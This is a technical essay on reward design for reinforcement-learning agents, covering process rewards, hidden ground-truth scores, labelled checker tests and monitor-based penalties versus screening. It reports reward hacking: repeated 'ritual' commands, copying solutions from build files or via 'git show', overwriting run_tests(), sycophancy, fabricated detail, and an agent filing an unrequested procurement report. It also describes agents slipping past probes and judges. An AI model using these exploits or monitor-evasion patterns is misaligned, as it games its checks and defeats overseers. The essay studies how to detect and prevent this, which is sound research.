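On the file-handling jobs, keeping the credit for too long led to episodes bloated with unnecessary compliance. Li and Shi prevented this by phasing out the path rewards once the agent had learned the rules. In theorem proving, they also tried giving a credit only if the proof eventually succeeded, which was the most consistent of the five designs. But this design gives no credit when every rollout fails, which is where path rewards were supposed to help most.

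A less strict condition requires the step itself to produce a usable result. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses this condition for agents that work in Atlassian's business software. The agent earns a bonus for a step only if the step leaves the system in a valid state, and it loses reward for creating duplicates or making too many calls. But the total reward can't fall below 0, so a rollout already at 0 loses nothing more for further damage. The penalties are therefore weakest in the worst rollouts.

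### A signal that can only subtract

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) trains coding and terminal agents with three levels of reward, but gives no positive reward for single actions. The outcome reward $\alpha$ is 1 if the rollout passes the task's tests and −1 otherwise. The agent also writes a plan, and each stage of it, such as reproducing a bug, receives a reward $\beta$ of 1 if the agent achieved that stage's goal and −1 otherwise. The lowest-level reward, $\gamma$, applies to single steps and is either 0 or −1.

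The restriction on $\gamma$ is a response to reward hacking. Programs can check some of the stage goals, but a model has to judge others, and an agent may learn to impress the judge with rituals. If a goal calls for repeated attempts at a fix, for example, the agent can run the same test several times without fixing anything. Wang and colleagues wrote checkers for six such habits:

- running the same command three times in a row
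- running commands that do nothing or only wait
- printing fixed text from the shell
- writing scripts that only print fixed text
- taking a step without using any tool, except at the end
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed.

Since the best possible score on $\gamma$ is 0, the agent cannot farm it. Working through the formula for combining the three levels gives these rewards for a single step:

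| Rollout | Stage | Ordinary step | Step with a ritual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Achieved | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Not achieved | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Achieved | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | Not achieved | −1.2 | −1.2 |

A ritual lowers the reward substantially in a successful rollout, but much less in a failed one. If the judge approves a stage of a failed rollout because of the ritual, the ritual step's reward rises from −1.2 to −1, and the other steps in that stage rise to −0.8. The trainer compares steps from the same stage across rollouts, so when most of them score −1.2, the update would reinforce the ritual. The stage and step rewards apply only when no rollout in the group succeeds or at least 75% do. In all other groups, each step gets only the outcome reward, so rituals are not penalised.

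In practice the guard worked better than this suggests. A 9-billion-parameter model solved 44.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, before training and 56.0% after 30 steps of training with all three levels. Without $\gamma$ the score was 49.4%. The agent trained without $\gamma$ repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model and filled its context with placeholder commands, whereas the fully trained agent did almost none of this. The same checkers both penalised and counted the rituals, so the count would miss any new ones. The benchmark score is more convincing evidence, because the repository's own tests determine it. However, there appears to have been only one training run per version, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

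The method also provides less certainty than its name suggests. Lean checks whether a combination of conditions holds, but language models translate the plan into those conditions, divide the rollout into stages and judge many of the conditions. A stronger model reviewed 5,912 stage rewards and disagreed with 4.84% of them, most often because the judge had seen only part of a long rollout.

This is close to the 6% of false reports from Li and Shi's critic, but training succeeded here. The two error rates measure different things, and the agents and tasks also differed. Wang and colleagues also gave their judge much less influence than Li and Shi gave their critic. The judge's verdict adds or subtracts at most 0.5 alongside an outcome reward of 1 or −1, and separate programs penalise the easiest known ways to fool it.

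## Checking the reward against a separate record of what happened

When the average reward rises during training, the agent may be getting better at its task or better at exploiting the reward. Developers cannot tell which from the reward alone. They also need a ground-truth score that does not come from the reward programs, and records detailed enough to trace any disagreement between the two scores to particular tool calls.

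### A reward pipeline for the refund agent

For the invented refund agent, a pipeline of this kind has six stages.

1. The tool server logs every call with its arguments, its result and the time. The agent cannot write to this log.
2. When the rollout ends, a program compares the shop's whole database with a correct copy. Comparing only one refund record would miss a second refund on another order.
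3. Rule checkers read the log. They cover what the database does not show, such as whether the identity check came before the refund.
4. Each reward program computes its own number, and the pipeline stores all of them.
5. The trainer combines the numbers by adding, normalising or gating them.
6. A separate process computes the ground-truth score and stores it where the trainer has no access.

The log should also mark failures that the agent did not cause, such as a crash of the refund service. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on several kinds of agent task at once and excluded rollouts with infrastructure failures from both the comparison group and the update. Otherwise, if three refund rollouts succeed and a crash gives the fourth a reward of 0, the three successes look better than average only because of the crash. Rollouts that exceeded their time or token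 budget stayed in the group, since the agent may well have been at fault.

An office task from the same paper shows why the third stage matters. The user asked only for an evaluation of server vendors. An early version of the agent finished the evaluation but also submitted a procurement report for 1,682,000 to the company's finance system. The benchmark scored the rollout 0 because of that submission. A later version saved its report as a local file and passed.

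### The record of one rollout

This record fills in the earlier invented case in which the refund agent pays a customer who has failed the identity check.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Call 1 | Message asks the customer for a name and postcode |
| Call 2 | Order lookup returns a kettle, $40, eligible for a refund |
| Call 3 | Identity check returns "no match" |
| Call 4 | Refund tool pays $40 |
| Call 5 | Closing message confirms the refund |
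| Database comparison | Identical to the correct copy |
| Refund correct | +1 |
| Identity skipped | 0 |
| Format valid | +0.2 |
| Few calls | +0.2 |
| Combined reward | 1.4 |
| Ground-truth score, hidden from the trainer | 0, because the shop paid an unverified customer |

A developer who saw only the total of 1.4 could not tell this rollout from a perfect one. The separate entries show the fault, because they record that call 3 failed but the identity program applied no penalty.

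### When the reward rises and the ground truth does not

A single bad rollout could be an accident, so the developer also needs to track averages over training. In the next invented table, the ground-truth score is the share of requests that end with the correct outcome for a verified customer.

| Training step | Average reward | Refund correct | Reported identity skips | Ground-truth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
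| 0 | 0.61 | 55% | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.88 | 65% | 8% | 52% |
| 200 | 1.08 | 76% | 3% | 53% |
| 300 | 1.21 | 84% | 1% | 51% |

The reward and the ground-truth score rise together for the first 100 steps. After that, the reward keeps rising but the ground-truth score stays flat, and the gap between correct refunds and correct refunds to verified customers grows from 13 to 33 percentage points. Reported skips fall almost to zero over the same period, because the agent has mostly learned to call the identity check and ignore the result.

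A rising reward with a flat ground truth does not always mean hacking. Between steps 100 and 300, the reward in this example rises by 0.33, of which 0.07 comes from better formatting and shorter rollouts. If those two terms accounted for the whole rise, the agent might only have learned to format its work better and finish sooner. If the developer can score only 100 rollouts at each step, the standard error is about 5 points, so the drop from 53% to 51% is within sampling error. The growing gap is well outside it.

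In a training run by Zhang and colleagues, the log contained warning signs that the reward did not reflect. A model judge that helped score the office tasks was too lenient about malformed tool calls. At step 93, one rollout received the full reward of 1.0 even though the software had rejected 90 malformed calls over 144 turns. By step 95, rejected calls appeared in all 256 office rollouts used for training and affected 94.3% of all turns, and the reward then collapsed.

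Zhang and colleagues needed three rounds of repairs to stop this. They first subtracted 0.1 for each format error, and then shortened the rollouts, but the reward collapsed again after each change. Training became stable only when they ended each rollout at the first malformed call and gave it a reward of zero. They also stopped giving credit for actions the agent claimed to have taken but which had no observable effect.

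### Why training should not use the ground-truth score

Even if the ground-truth score is the better measure, adding it to the reward can make it less reliable, because it has gaps of its own that training can exploit. Suppose the refund agent's ground-truth program accepts any successful identity check in the log, including one for a different customer. While the score stays out of training, the agent gains nothing from this gap and may run into it in only one rollout in 200. If the score becomes part of the reward, rollouts that use the gap will earn more than rollouts that fail without using it, and training will make use of the gap more common. The score can then rise without any improvement in the agent, and the developer no longer has an independent measure that would show the problem.

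Choosing between checkpoints or reward designs by their ground-truth scores has a similar but weaker effect. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. Measuring the chosen checkpoint again on new requests removes this bias.

Once the score has exposed the failed identity checks, the developer should repair the reward program. To expose any remaining gaps, the ground truth then needs another source of evidence, such as the identity service's own records or a human reading a sample of rollouts. Simple gridworld tests have long used the same arrangement, in which the agent learns from a reward and the researchers keep a separate performance score. Thaman's benchmark also recomputes results independently of what the agent reports.

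### What can serve as ground truth

| Source | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | Whether the database contains the right changes | How the agent made them, and what it told the customer |
| Reference sequence of calls | Whether the agent took the expected steps | Whether a different route was just as good |
| Hidden tests | Whether the result works on cases the agent has not seen | Whether the agent did the work itself |
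| Human audit | Anything a reviewer can recognise in the records | Rare events, and anything the records leave out |

All four can also serve as training rewards, and the systems below mostly use them that way. The flaws they show as rewards are likely to affect them as ground truth too.

#### Final state

Comparing the final state with a correct one lets the agent reach the goal by any route. This check works best with an all-or-nothing score, as in MUA-RL, a 2025 method that trains an agent in conversation with a simulated user. The agent gets credit only for complete success, so it cannot collect reward by repeating the easy parts of a task.

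An all-or-nothing reward provides very little signal on hard tasks. Zhang and colleagues also used one for CodeWorld, their set of tasks in which an agent adds a feature to an existing program. Before training, the agent failed all eight attempts on 83% of the tasks. For office tasks, they gave partial credit instead. A rollout with a score $s$ below 0.70 earned $s$, and any higher score earned 1. This provides a signal on hard tasks, but an agent can earn full reward with up to 30% of the score missing.

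#### A reference sequence of calls

A developer can instead compare the agent's calls with those of a known solution. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, built 20 simulated services, including a bank and a shop, with 343 tools between them. A teacher model solved tasks on these services, and its calls became the reference for training four smaller models. The reward was

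$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{validity}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{coverage}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{name}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{value}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{efficiency}}.$$

Validity measures whether the calls are well formed and run without errors. Coverage is the share of reference steps that the agent completes in an allowed order. The name term is the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference, and the efficiency term is negative if the agent makes too many calls.

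Coverage compares the names of a call's arguments but not their values. A refund call with an order number and an amount therefore counts as a match even if the amount is wrong. To address this, Abdelaziz and colleagues added the value term, which is the average share of argument values that agree with the reference. Its weight is 0.1, so a wrong value still lowers the reward only slightly.

For example, the refund agent's reference might consist of an order lookup with one argument, an identity check with two and a refund with two.

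| Invented rollout | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the reference exactly | 1.30 |
| Makes the same calls but refunds the wrong amount | 1.28 |
| Refunds the right amount after one extra lookup with another tool | 1.25 |

Refunding the wrong amount lowers the reward by only 0.017, because one of the two values in one of the three calls is wrong, which lowers the value term by a sixth. The extra lookup is within the efficiency allowance, but it lowers the name term by a quarter and the reward by 0.05. For this task, an agent that refunds the wrong amount therefore gets a higher reward than one that makes an extra lookup to check and refunds the right amount.

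Abdelaziz and colleagues tested the trained models on separate benchmarks, which is the right way to find out whether a gap like this matters in practice. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that measures task completion, all four models improved by 3.5 to 6.8 points. Removing the value term for one model lowered its τ²-bench score from 28.6 to 24.5 but raised its multi-turn tool-calling score from 29.0 to 30.6. The value term probably helps in conversations with customers, but the comparison appears to rest on one training run per version.

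The reference may also contain mistakes. Abdelaziz and colleagues replayed every teacher conversation on a freshly reset service and discarded those in which more than 30% of the calls failed. Conversations with some failed calls can still remain, and a call that runs without an error can be the wrong one.

#### Hidden tests

In coding tasks, developers usually run tests that the agent cannot see. In CodeWorld, a program applied the agent's changes in an isolated environment and gave a reward of 1 only if all the tests for the new and existing features passed.

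The tests worked as intended, but many of the solutions were not the agent's own. Zhang and colleagues found that models searched the disk for existing solutions left in their working environment and copied them. In one early training run, this happened in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. These figures imply that at most 29% of rollouts earned a reward, and at most 16% did so without copying. The rewards therefore greatly overstated the models' programming skill.

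In one CodeWorld task, the model copied the finished feature from a folder of build files. In other rollouts, models recovered the solution from installation packages, software caches or a second copy of the source. In one SWE-bench Verified task, the model used `git show` to retrieve the official fix from the project's history.

Zhang and colleagues report seeing this behaviour in training and evaluation rollouts, but do not explain how they detected or counted it. The obvious method would be to search the logged commands for known patterns that are easy to find, such as `git show` or a copy from a build folder. If they did this, 12.33% could be an underestimate, because the search would miss any route that nobody had thought of.

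They repaired the environments by deleting the exposed project history, build files, installed copies of the target projects and duplicate source folders. They also isolated the test files and restored protected ones before scoring, so that an agent could not change the tests. They do not report how often copying happened afterwards, so it is unclear how complete the repair was.

The copying also occurred during evaluation on SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench, so a separate benchmark is not automatically an independent check. If solutions are accessible in both the training tasks and the benchmark, an agent that has learned to look for them will score higher on both.

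#### Human audit

People can recognise exploits that no program tests for, but they are slow and expensive, so they can read only a sample of rollouts. If they find no exploits in 300 randomly chosen rollouts, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about a bank's referral programme. They compared a model judge with human reviewers on 1,025 answers and examined all 291 disagreements by hand. In 103 cases, the judge had missed a real error. But in 70 cases, the reviewers had flagged an error only because the annotation software had garbled a currency symbol, and in another 40 they had overlooked missing information that the judge had noticed. Most of the remaining disagreements concerned harmless details that the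 agent had added without support from its evidence.

### When the reference answer is wrong

In customer support, a convenient reference is the reply that a human operator gave to the same question. To test how reliable such replies are, Stoianov and colleagues used a GPT-5.2 agent to split 2,760 of them into 8,680 factual claims and look for each claim in the support agent's knowledge base and customer records. The GPT-5.2 agent found full support for 74.8% of the claims, and only 54.8% of the replies had no unresolved claims.

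Most of the unsupported claims were probably true. Operators can see records that the agent cannot, and about half of the unresolved claims concerned missing or incomplete customer data. A manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected. In a test on 100 examples, only 66% of the gaps the verifier reported were real, though it found 90% of the real ones. If those rates hold for all the replies, about 18% of the claims lacked support, rather than 25%.

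A true reply can still be a bad reference if it depends on information the agent doesn't have. For example, an operator may know from an internal record that a bonus will arrive on Friday. Rewarding the agent for giving the same date teaches it to promise dates it can't know.

#### A reward for individual claims

Stoianov and colleagues therefore based the reward on claims instead of whole replies. Precision, $p$, measures how well the evidence that the agent retrieved in that rollout supports the claims in its answer. Coverage, $c$, measures how much of the operator's reply the answer includes. It can count all the operator's claims or only the verified ones. A standard way to combine the two is

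$$F_1 = \frac{2pc}{p+c},$$

which is low whenever either quantity is low.

They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on several versions of the reward and tested each on 500 past conversations. The hallucination rate is the share of text answers in which a GPT-5.5 judge found an unsupported claim, a distorted claim, or a breach of the response rules. Intent match is the share of all outcomes that addressed what the customer needed.

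| Reward | Hallucination | Intent match | Replies with a text answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of all operator claims | 82.4% | 89.4% | 81.6% |
| Coverage of verified claims | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| Precision | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| $F_1$ with all claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| $F_1$ with verified claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |

When rewarded for coverage alone, the agent addressed the customer's question but made things up most of the time. Rewarding precision alone made it more accurate, but it addressed the customer's need less often. Restricting $F_1$ to verified claims reduced hallucinations by 6.6 points, and the agent answered just as often. The reference therefore contributed to the hallucinations, but most of the difference between these rewards came from whether unsupported claims lowered the reward.

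Agents trained on $F_1$ almost stopped searching the knowledge base and answered from memorised patterns. A bonus for retrieving the relevant sections reduced the hallucination rate from 32.5% to 26.7%, but doubling the bonus raised it to 30.7%. The total reward could not exceed 1, so a larger bonus let the agent reach the maximum with a less accurate answer.

#### Adding the response rules

An answer can be accurate and still break a rule. For example, the agent's tools may show how much the inviter earns, but the agent must not tell the invited friend. Stoianov and colleagues had a judge score how well each answer followed the rules, from 0 to 1, and multiplied the reward by $0.4 + 0.6g$, where $g$ is that score. This is a soft gate, because even the worst violation leaves 40% of the reward. With the gate, the hallucination rate fell from 26.7% to 17.2%, while intent match fell only from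 60.2% to 59.1%. Since the hallucination rate includes rule violations, some of its drop may come from better compliance rather than fewer invented facts.

They then replaced $F_1$ with $p(0.3 + 0.7c)$ and adjusted coverage for whether the answer addressed the customer's need. The new formula rewards accuracy more than $F_1$ does when the answer covers little of the reference. If $p$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 0.1, raising $p$ by 0.1 adds 0.005 to $F_1$ but 0.037 to the new formula. Hallucinations fell from 17.2% to 12.3%.

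The largest gain in helpfulness came from replacing the general compliance score with specific penalties. Support-quality assessors commented on 674 of the agent's answers, and Stoianov and colleagues turned the recurring complaints into 14 yes/no checks. They kept the ten that flagged more than 5% of the agent's conversations and flagged the agent clearly more often than human operators. The second condition is sensible because a check that flags experienced operators just as often probably penalises normal behaviour.

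These checks and a penalty for missing the customer's need determined a new multiplier with the same 40% minimum. With the rest of the reward unchanged, intent match rose from 60.5% to 70.5% and text answers rose from 78.2% to 89.3%, while hallucinations fell from 12.3% to 8.1%. The final version added penalties for overlong and malformed output, which changed each figure by one percentage point or less.

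The 10-point rise in intent match is partly to be expected, because the new reward penalised missing the customer's intent. GPT-5.5 was also the judge both in training and on the benchmark, so the benchmark was not fully independent of the reward. Three other judge models also measured a lower hallucination rate for the final agent than for a version of the same model trained to imitate GPT-5.5, but their rates for the final agent ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%. The hallucination rate was 7.1% on 500 conversations from two weeks later, which were not used to choose the reward.

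#### Results with live customers

Live tests are stronger evidence because the training reward did not include their results. In an eight-day randomised trial, the final agent closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the bank's existing rule-based bot. Operator time per customer fell by 30.4%. The share of customers who contacted support again within 48 hours also fell, from 34.1% to 28.9%, which suggests that the agent did not raise the closure rate just by ending conversations without solving the problem. Reviewers found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 conversation segments.

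This trial compared whole systems, including a new knowledge base and new tools, so it does not show how much the reward contributed. An earlier nine-day trial is more useful for that because it included the version trained by imitation.

| Agent | Closed without an operator | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to imitate GPT-5.5 | 82.2% | 3.1% |
| Trained on the final reward | 84.4% | 0.9% |

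In 800 conversations with each agent, reviewers found unsupported factual claims in 5.0% of the imitating agent's answers and 0.6% of those from the agent trained with the claim-level reward. The difference in closure rates was small, so much of the benefit of the claim-level reward was in accuracy.

The same trial also tested a version of the agent that had been rewarded for following templates of good operator replies. A judge that Stoianov and colleagues had calibrated against human preferences favoured this version's answers over the final agent's in 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, but with live customers this version closed only 78.6% of conversations. It also hallucinated much more often on the benchmark, at a rate of 23.5%, so the templates may not be why it did worse. Still, the template score was a bad proxy, because a developer who relied on it would have deployed the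 wrong agent.

All these agents could only look things up and answer questions, so the results are weak evidence about agents that can issue refunds. Those agents' mistakes cost more, and the final state of the database provides an additional check on their work.

### Testing the reward on labelled cases

Developers can find some flaws before training by testing the reward on examples with known answers. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) does this for office tasks that have no ready-made reward. Language models write checks for each task, and every check must return the evidence for its verdict, such as "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". A check that could not run gets a separate status, so a broken check isn't mistaken for a failed task.

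The system then tests the checks on three kinds of labelled case. Control cases should pass, error cases break the requirement, and boundary cases are near misses. For the refund agent's identity program, a small invented set could look like this:

| Case | Correct verdict | Original program |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check succeeds, then refund | No violation | No violation |
| Refund with no identity check | Violation | Violation |
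| Identity check fails, then refund | Violation | No violation |
| Identity check fails, second one succeeds, then refund | No violation | No violation |

The third case exposes the flaw that caused the problems above. Reporting a violation whenever any identity check fails would fix the third case but get the fourth wrong, so honest agents would be penalized whenever a customer mistyped a postcode.

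Reward Engine would reject this repair. It accepts a change only if it fixes at least one failure, keeps every verdict that was already correct and leaves no case undecided. It would accept a repair that requires a successful check for the same customer before the refund. After testing, the system freezes the reward checks while the agent works, so any improvement in the score comes from better work, not an easier test.

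The procedure depends heavily on the labels. Language models assign them, and Feng and colleagues did not measure how accurate they are. If a label is wrong, the system will reject any later repair that contradicts it. The cases cover only flaws that a person or model has thought of. Because they are deliberately chosen, they cannot show how often a checker will miss violations or raise false alarms in real rollouts. Those rates determine whether a penalty can work at all, and estimating them requires labels on a random sample of rollouts.

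Feng and colleagues compared the finished checks with the official graders of two benchmarks. When the grader ranked one attempt above another, the checks gave the same order or a tie in 82% of pairs on one benchmark and 81% on the other. This measure is lenient because it accepts ties, and the system may have seen some of the attempts while building the checks.

Feng and colleagues also used the checks to revise and select the agent's work. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all three attempts rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on one benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the other. Always delivering the revised version raised these shares further, to 56.0% and 87.5%, but its average scores were lower. They did not use the checks as a reward for reinforcement learning. That would be a much harder test of the checks, because training would reinforce any exploit that the labelled cases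 had missed.

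## Penalising reward hacking when a monitor detects it

Labelled cases and rule checkers cover only the exploits someone has anticipated. To catch others, a developer can have a monitor read every rollout during training and judge whether the agent exploited the reward. The developer can then penalise the flagged rollouts or exclude them from the update.

### Penalising and screening

A penalised rollout stays in its group with a lower reward. With screening, the trainer removes the flagged rollout before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so it compares the remaining rollouts only with each other.

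In the next hypothetical group, the refund agent attempts the same request four times. One attempt succeeds without cheating, two fail without cheating, and one earns the full task reward by faking the identity check, which the monitor flags.

| Rollout | Advantage with no monitor | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | +1 | +1.73 | +1.41 | +1.41 |
| Flagged exploit | +1 | −0.58 | −1.41 | none |
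| Each honest failure | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |

A penalty of 1 cancels the task reward, so training discourages the exploit as much as an honest failure. A penalty of 2 discourages it more, while screening neither encourages nor discourages it. The difference matters most when no honest attempt succeeds. If a group contains one flagged exploit and three honest failures, screening leaves three equal rewards, which provide no training signal, whereas a penalty of 2 gives the exploit an advantage of −1.73.

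Neither the penalty nor screening helps with an exploit that the monitor misses. Suppose a group of four attempts contains two exploits and two honest failures, and the monitor catches only one exploit. The missed exploit then has the highest reward in the group, with an advantage of +1.73 under a penalty of 1 and +1.41 under screening.

A trainer can also scale the reward down according to how likely the monitor rates the response to be a hack. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to find flaws in a reward model and another, the auditor, to recognise responses that exploit them. Each reward is then multiplied by a power of the auditor's estimate that the response is genuine. For Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the rate of cheating on coding tasks from 56.9% to 18.4%, still well above the 3.8% measured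 before reinforcement learning, and the model solved slightly more problems. Scaling a positive reward never takes it below zero, so an exploit can still earn more than an honest failure with a reward of 0.

### A benchmark with overwritable tests

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025), in *Steering RL Training*, built an open-source environment to compare penalties with screening. Qwen3-4B wrote solutions to programming problems, which a function called `run_tests()` checked. A correct solution earned a reward of 3, and a correctly formatted answer earned 0.5. The prompt named the function but did not reveal that the model could replace the real tests by defining its own `run_tests()`. Each rollout was a single answer with no tool calls or written reasoning, so these results are only indirect evidence about agents.

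Before training, the model used or tried to use the loophole in 0.09% of its answers. Without a monitor, it learned to use it within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, it hacked on 79% of test problems, and on another 14% it replaced the tests but also solved the problem.

The benchmark tested five monitors, with three seeds for each setup. One used the true labels, and two used the true labels with random errors, which made them 90% and 70% accurate. The fourth was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and it was about 80% accurate during training with a penalty. The fifth was a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its accuracy fell to about 50% during training, but it still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. The penalty was 3, the same as the reward for a correct solution.

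With the true labels, the hacking rate was about 0% with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the loophole. With the probe, none of the three penalised runs learned to hack, but one of the three screened runs did. With the judge, two of the three screened runs learned to hack.

Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20% in four screened runs and one penalised run. *Steering RL Training* concludes that penalties suppress hacking better than screening does. That may be right, but five monitors and three seeds should give only 15 runs of each kind. If the two methods worked equally well, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about a third of the time.

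Penalties also damaged coding ability more than screening did when the monitor was inaccurate. With equally accurate monitors, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than penalised ones (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3). A plausible reason is that GRPO applies a penalty to the whole answer, so a false flag discourages everything in it, including good code, whereas screening only drops the answer.

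#### Two ways the interventions failed

One penalised run learned to hack even though its monitor was 90% accurate, because the penalty was too small. A flagged hack earned 0.5 for its format, and a missed one earned 3.5. The average was therefore

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. A penalty above about 3.3 would have reversed this.

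This calculation cannot be the whole explanation. Hacking is even more rewarding when the monitor is 70% accurate, yet none of the three penalised runs with that monitor went above 20% hacking. With so few seeds, the low rates could be luck.

Some screened runs failed because the monitor flagged too much. Once screening removed more than half the answers, the few hacks that got through made up a large share of each update. In one of these runs, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens. The judge was much less accurate on long answers, so it missed more hacks. This looks like a model learning to exploit its monitor, though *Steering RL Training* calls the evidence suggestive.

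#### Telling the model that hacking is acceptable

The benchmark also tested inoculation prompting, which needs no monitor. During training, a system prompt tells the model that exploiting the tests is acceptable or even wanted. The developer removes this prompt afterwards, hoping the model has learned to hack only when asked.

Inoculation gave modest protection that varied a lot between runs. Some models rarely hacked once the prompt was removed, while others had learned the behaviour almost completely. The most protective prompt asked the model to pass the tests and described the loophole, but it also reduced coding performance the most. Earlier work had used inoculation successfully in supervised fine-tuning and to stop reward hacking from spreading into wider misbehaviour. The benchmark did not test for this spread, so inoculation may still be useful for preventing it.

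### When the monitor's errors follow a pattern

The same three researchers, Wong, Engels and Nanda, got less encouraging results in a larger study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They used ten seeds per setup and trained for up to 400 steps instead of 200. They kept the coding environment and added two others, including a medical environment that had also appeared in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a conference version of the benchmark.

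In the medical environment, patients ask a question and suggest an answer that is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. Hacking here means sycophancy, which is a poor strategy even for earning reward because the correct answer earns twice as much. In the third environment, the model writes short biographies and earns extra reward for detail, so it learns to invent facts.

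Wong and colleagues trained the probes on data from other tasks, such as examples of deception, because a developer usually has no examples of a hack that training has yet to produce. The judge was Qwen3 235B, with a prompt that described reward hacking only in general terms. This is how the monitors performed on labelled answers before the trainer used them:

| Environment | Monitor | Accuracy | Hacks caught | Other answers wrongly flagged |
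|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% |
| Coding | Judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% |
| Medical | Probe | 62% | 18% | 10.4% |
| Medical | Judge | 65% | 14% | 3.2% |
| Biography | Probe | 69% | 62% | 27.1% |
| Biography | Judge | 58% | 29% | 25.4% |

In the coding environment, most runs still learned to hack when the penalty relied on one of these monitors. Simulated monitors with random errors worked as well or better, even when they were no more accurate. The model can't learn to exploit random errors. But a real monitor misses some kinds of hack more often than others, so training can favour those kinds, as with the refund agent's disguised identity check.

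The model trained against the probe first settled on hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Its internal activations changed later, when hacking was already common, and the probe then gave similar text a lower score. The model may have learned to fool the probe, or it may have stopped representing hacks as deceptive after much training on them. The second explanation fits less well with some runs in which the activations also shifted but hacking never became common.

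Hacks that got past the judge were more likely to come with reassuring text. With the judge in place, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature had a tiny correlation with the judge's mistakes, around −0.03, so each alone explains very little of the judge's failure.

#### Accuracy before training is a poor guide

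Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about equally accurate as judges, at 85% and 86%. But models trained against GLM 5.1, the more capable judge, hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs, and it prevented hacking completely when they repeated those runs. It also suppressed hacking on seven new seeds, but on those seeds the model's activations shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. This method is also expensive, because it requires first training a model to hack, and it relies on the next run finding the same hack.

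### Where the two studies agree and clash

The results for perfect monitors are compatible. In the benchmark, screening with the true labels let hacking rise gradually to 0.9%. In the later study's longer runs, such screening failed outright in four of ten seeds, even though it removed every hack.

This happened because a response was labelled a hack only if the model replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. When the model replaced the tests but also solved the problem, the answer stayed in training and earned the full reward, so training kept reinforcing the replacement of tests. A refund agent would have the same problem if the trainer screened out unverified refunds only when the amount was wrong. It is safer to flag every replacement of the tests, as a deterministic rule penalty would, whether or not the answer is correct.

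Penalising with a probe gave the benchmark's best realistic result, but Wong and colleagues recommend using probes for screening, because screening prevented the shift in activations. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the probes. The benchmark's probe was trained on examples of the hack and separated hacks from other answers almost perfectly on held-out data, while Wong and colleagues' probe was trained on unrelated deception data. When they penalised with a probe trained on examples of the hack, they also suppressed hacking.

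Screening also did not stop the model from using hacks that the later probe had missed from the start, and it brought no benefit for judges. The case for screening with probes therefore rests mainly on keeping the probe working, and less on preventing hacking.

#### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and how readily the monitor flagged answers. Small or infrequent penalties did not stop hacking, but stronger ones did. When the monitor was a probe, stronger penalties also tended to shift activations more, although the correlation was weak.

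At the strongest setting, the penalty grew with the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and typically submitted a valid function that just returned its input. When the probe flags nearly everything in a group, a useless answer with a low probe score has the highest reward, so training reinforces it. This resembles the inaction trap, but here the penalty also fell on honest attempts that the probe flagged.

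#### Why easier problems help

Giving the model easier problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in every run on the standard problems, 20% of which it could solve at the start. On an easier set, where it could solve 49% at the start, it learned to hack in 60% of runs. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not just delay hacking.

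A likely reason is that GRPO gives rare successes large advantages. In a group of 16 answers, a hack gets an advantage of +3.87 if the other 15 fail, but only +0.88 if eight of them are correct.

Easier problems also make a penalty more effective. With the benchmark's rewards and a monitor that is 90% accurate, a hack earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $s$ earns

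$$0.5 + 3s - 0.3 = 0.2 + 3s,$$

where the 0.3 is the average cost of false flags. Honest work therefore pays better only when the model can solve the problem more than 20% of the time. Wong and colleagues use a success rate of 35%, which gives 1.25 for honest work, but many hard problems will fall below the threshold.

#### Combining the improvements

In the medical and biography environments, Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with a monitor that flagged more answers. They also used a more capable judge or, when the monitor was a probe, replaced the penalty with screening.

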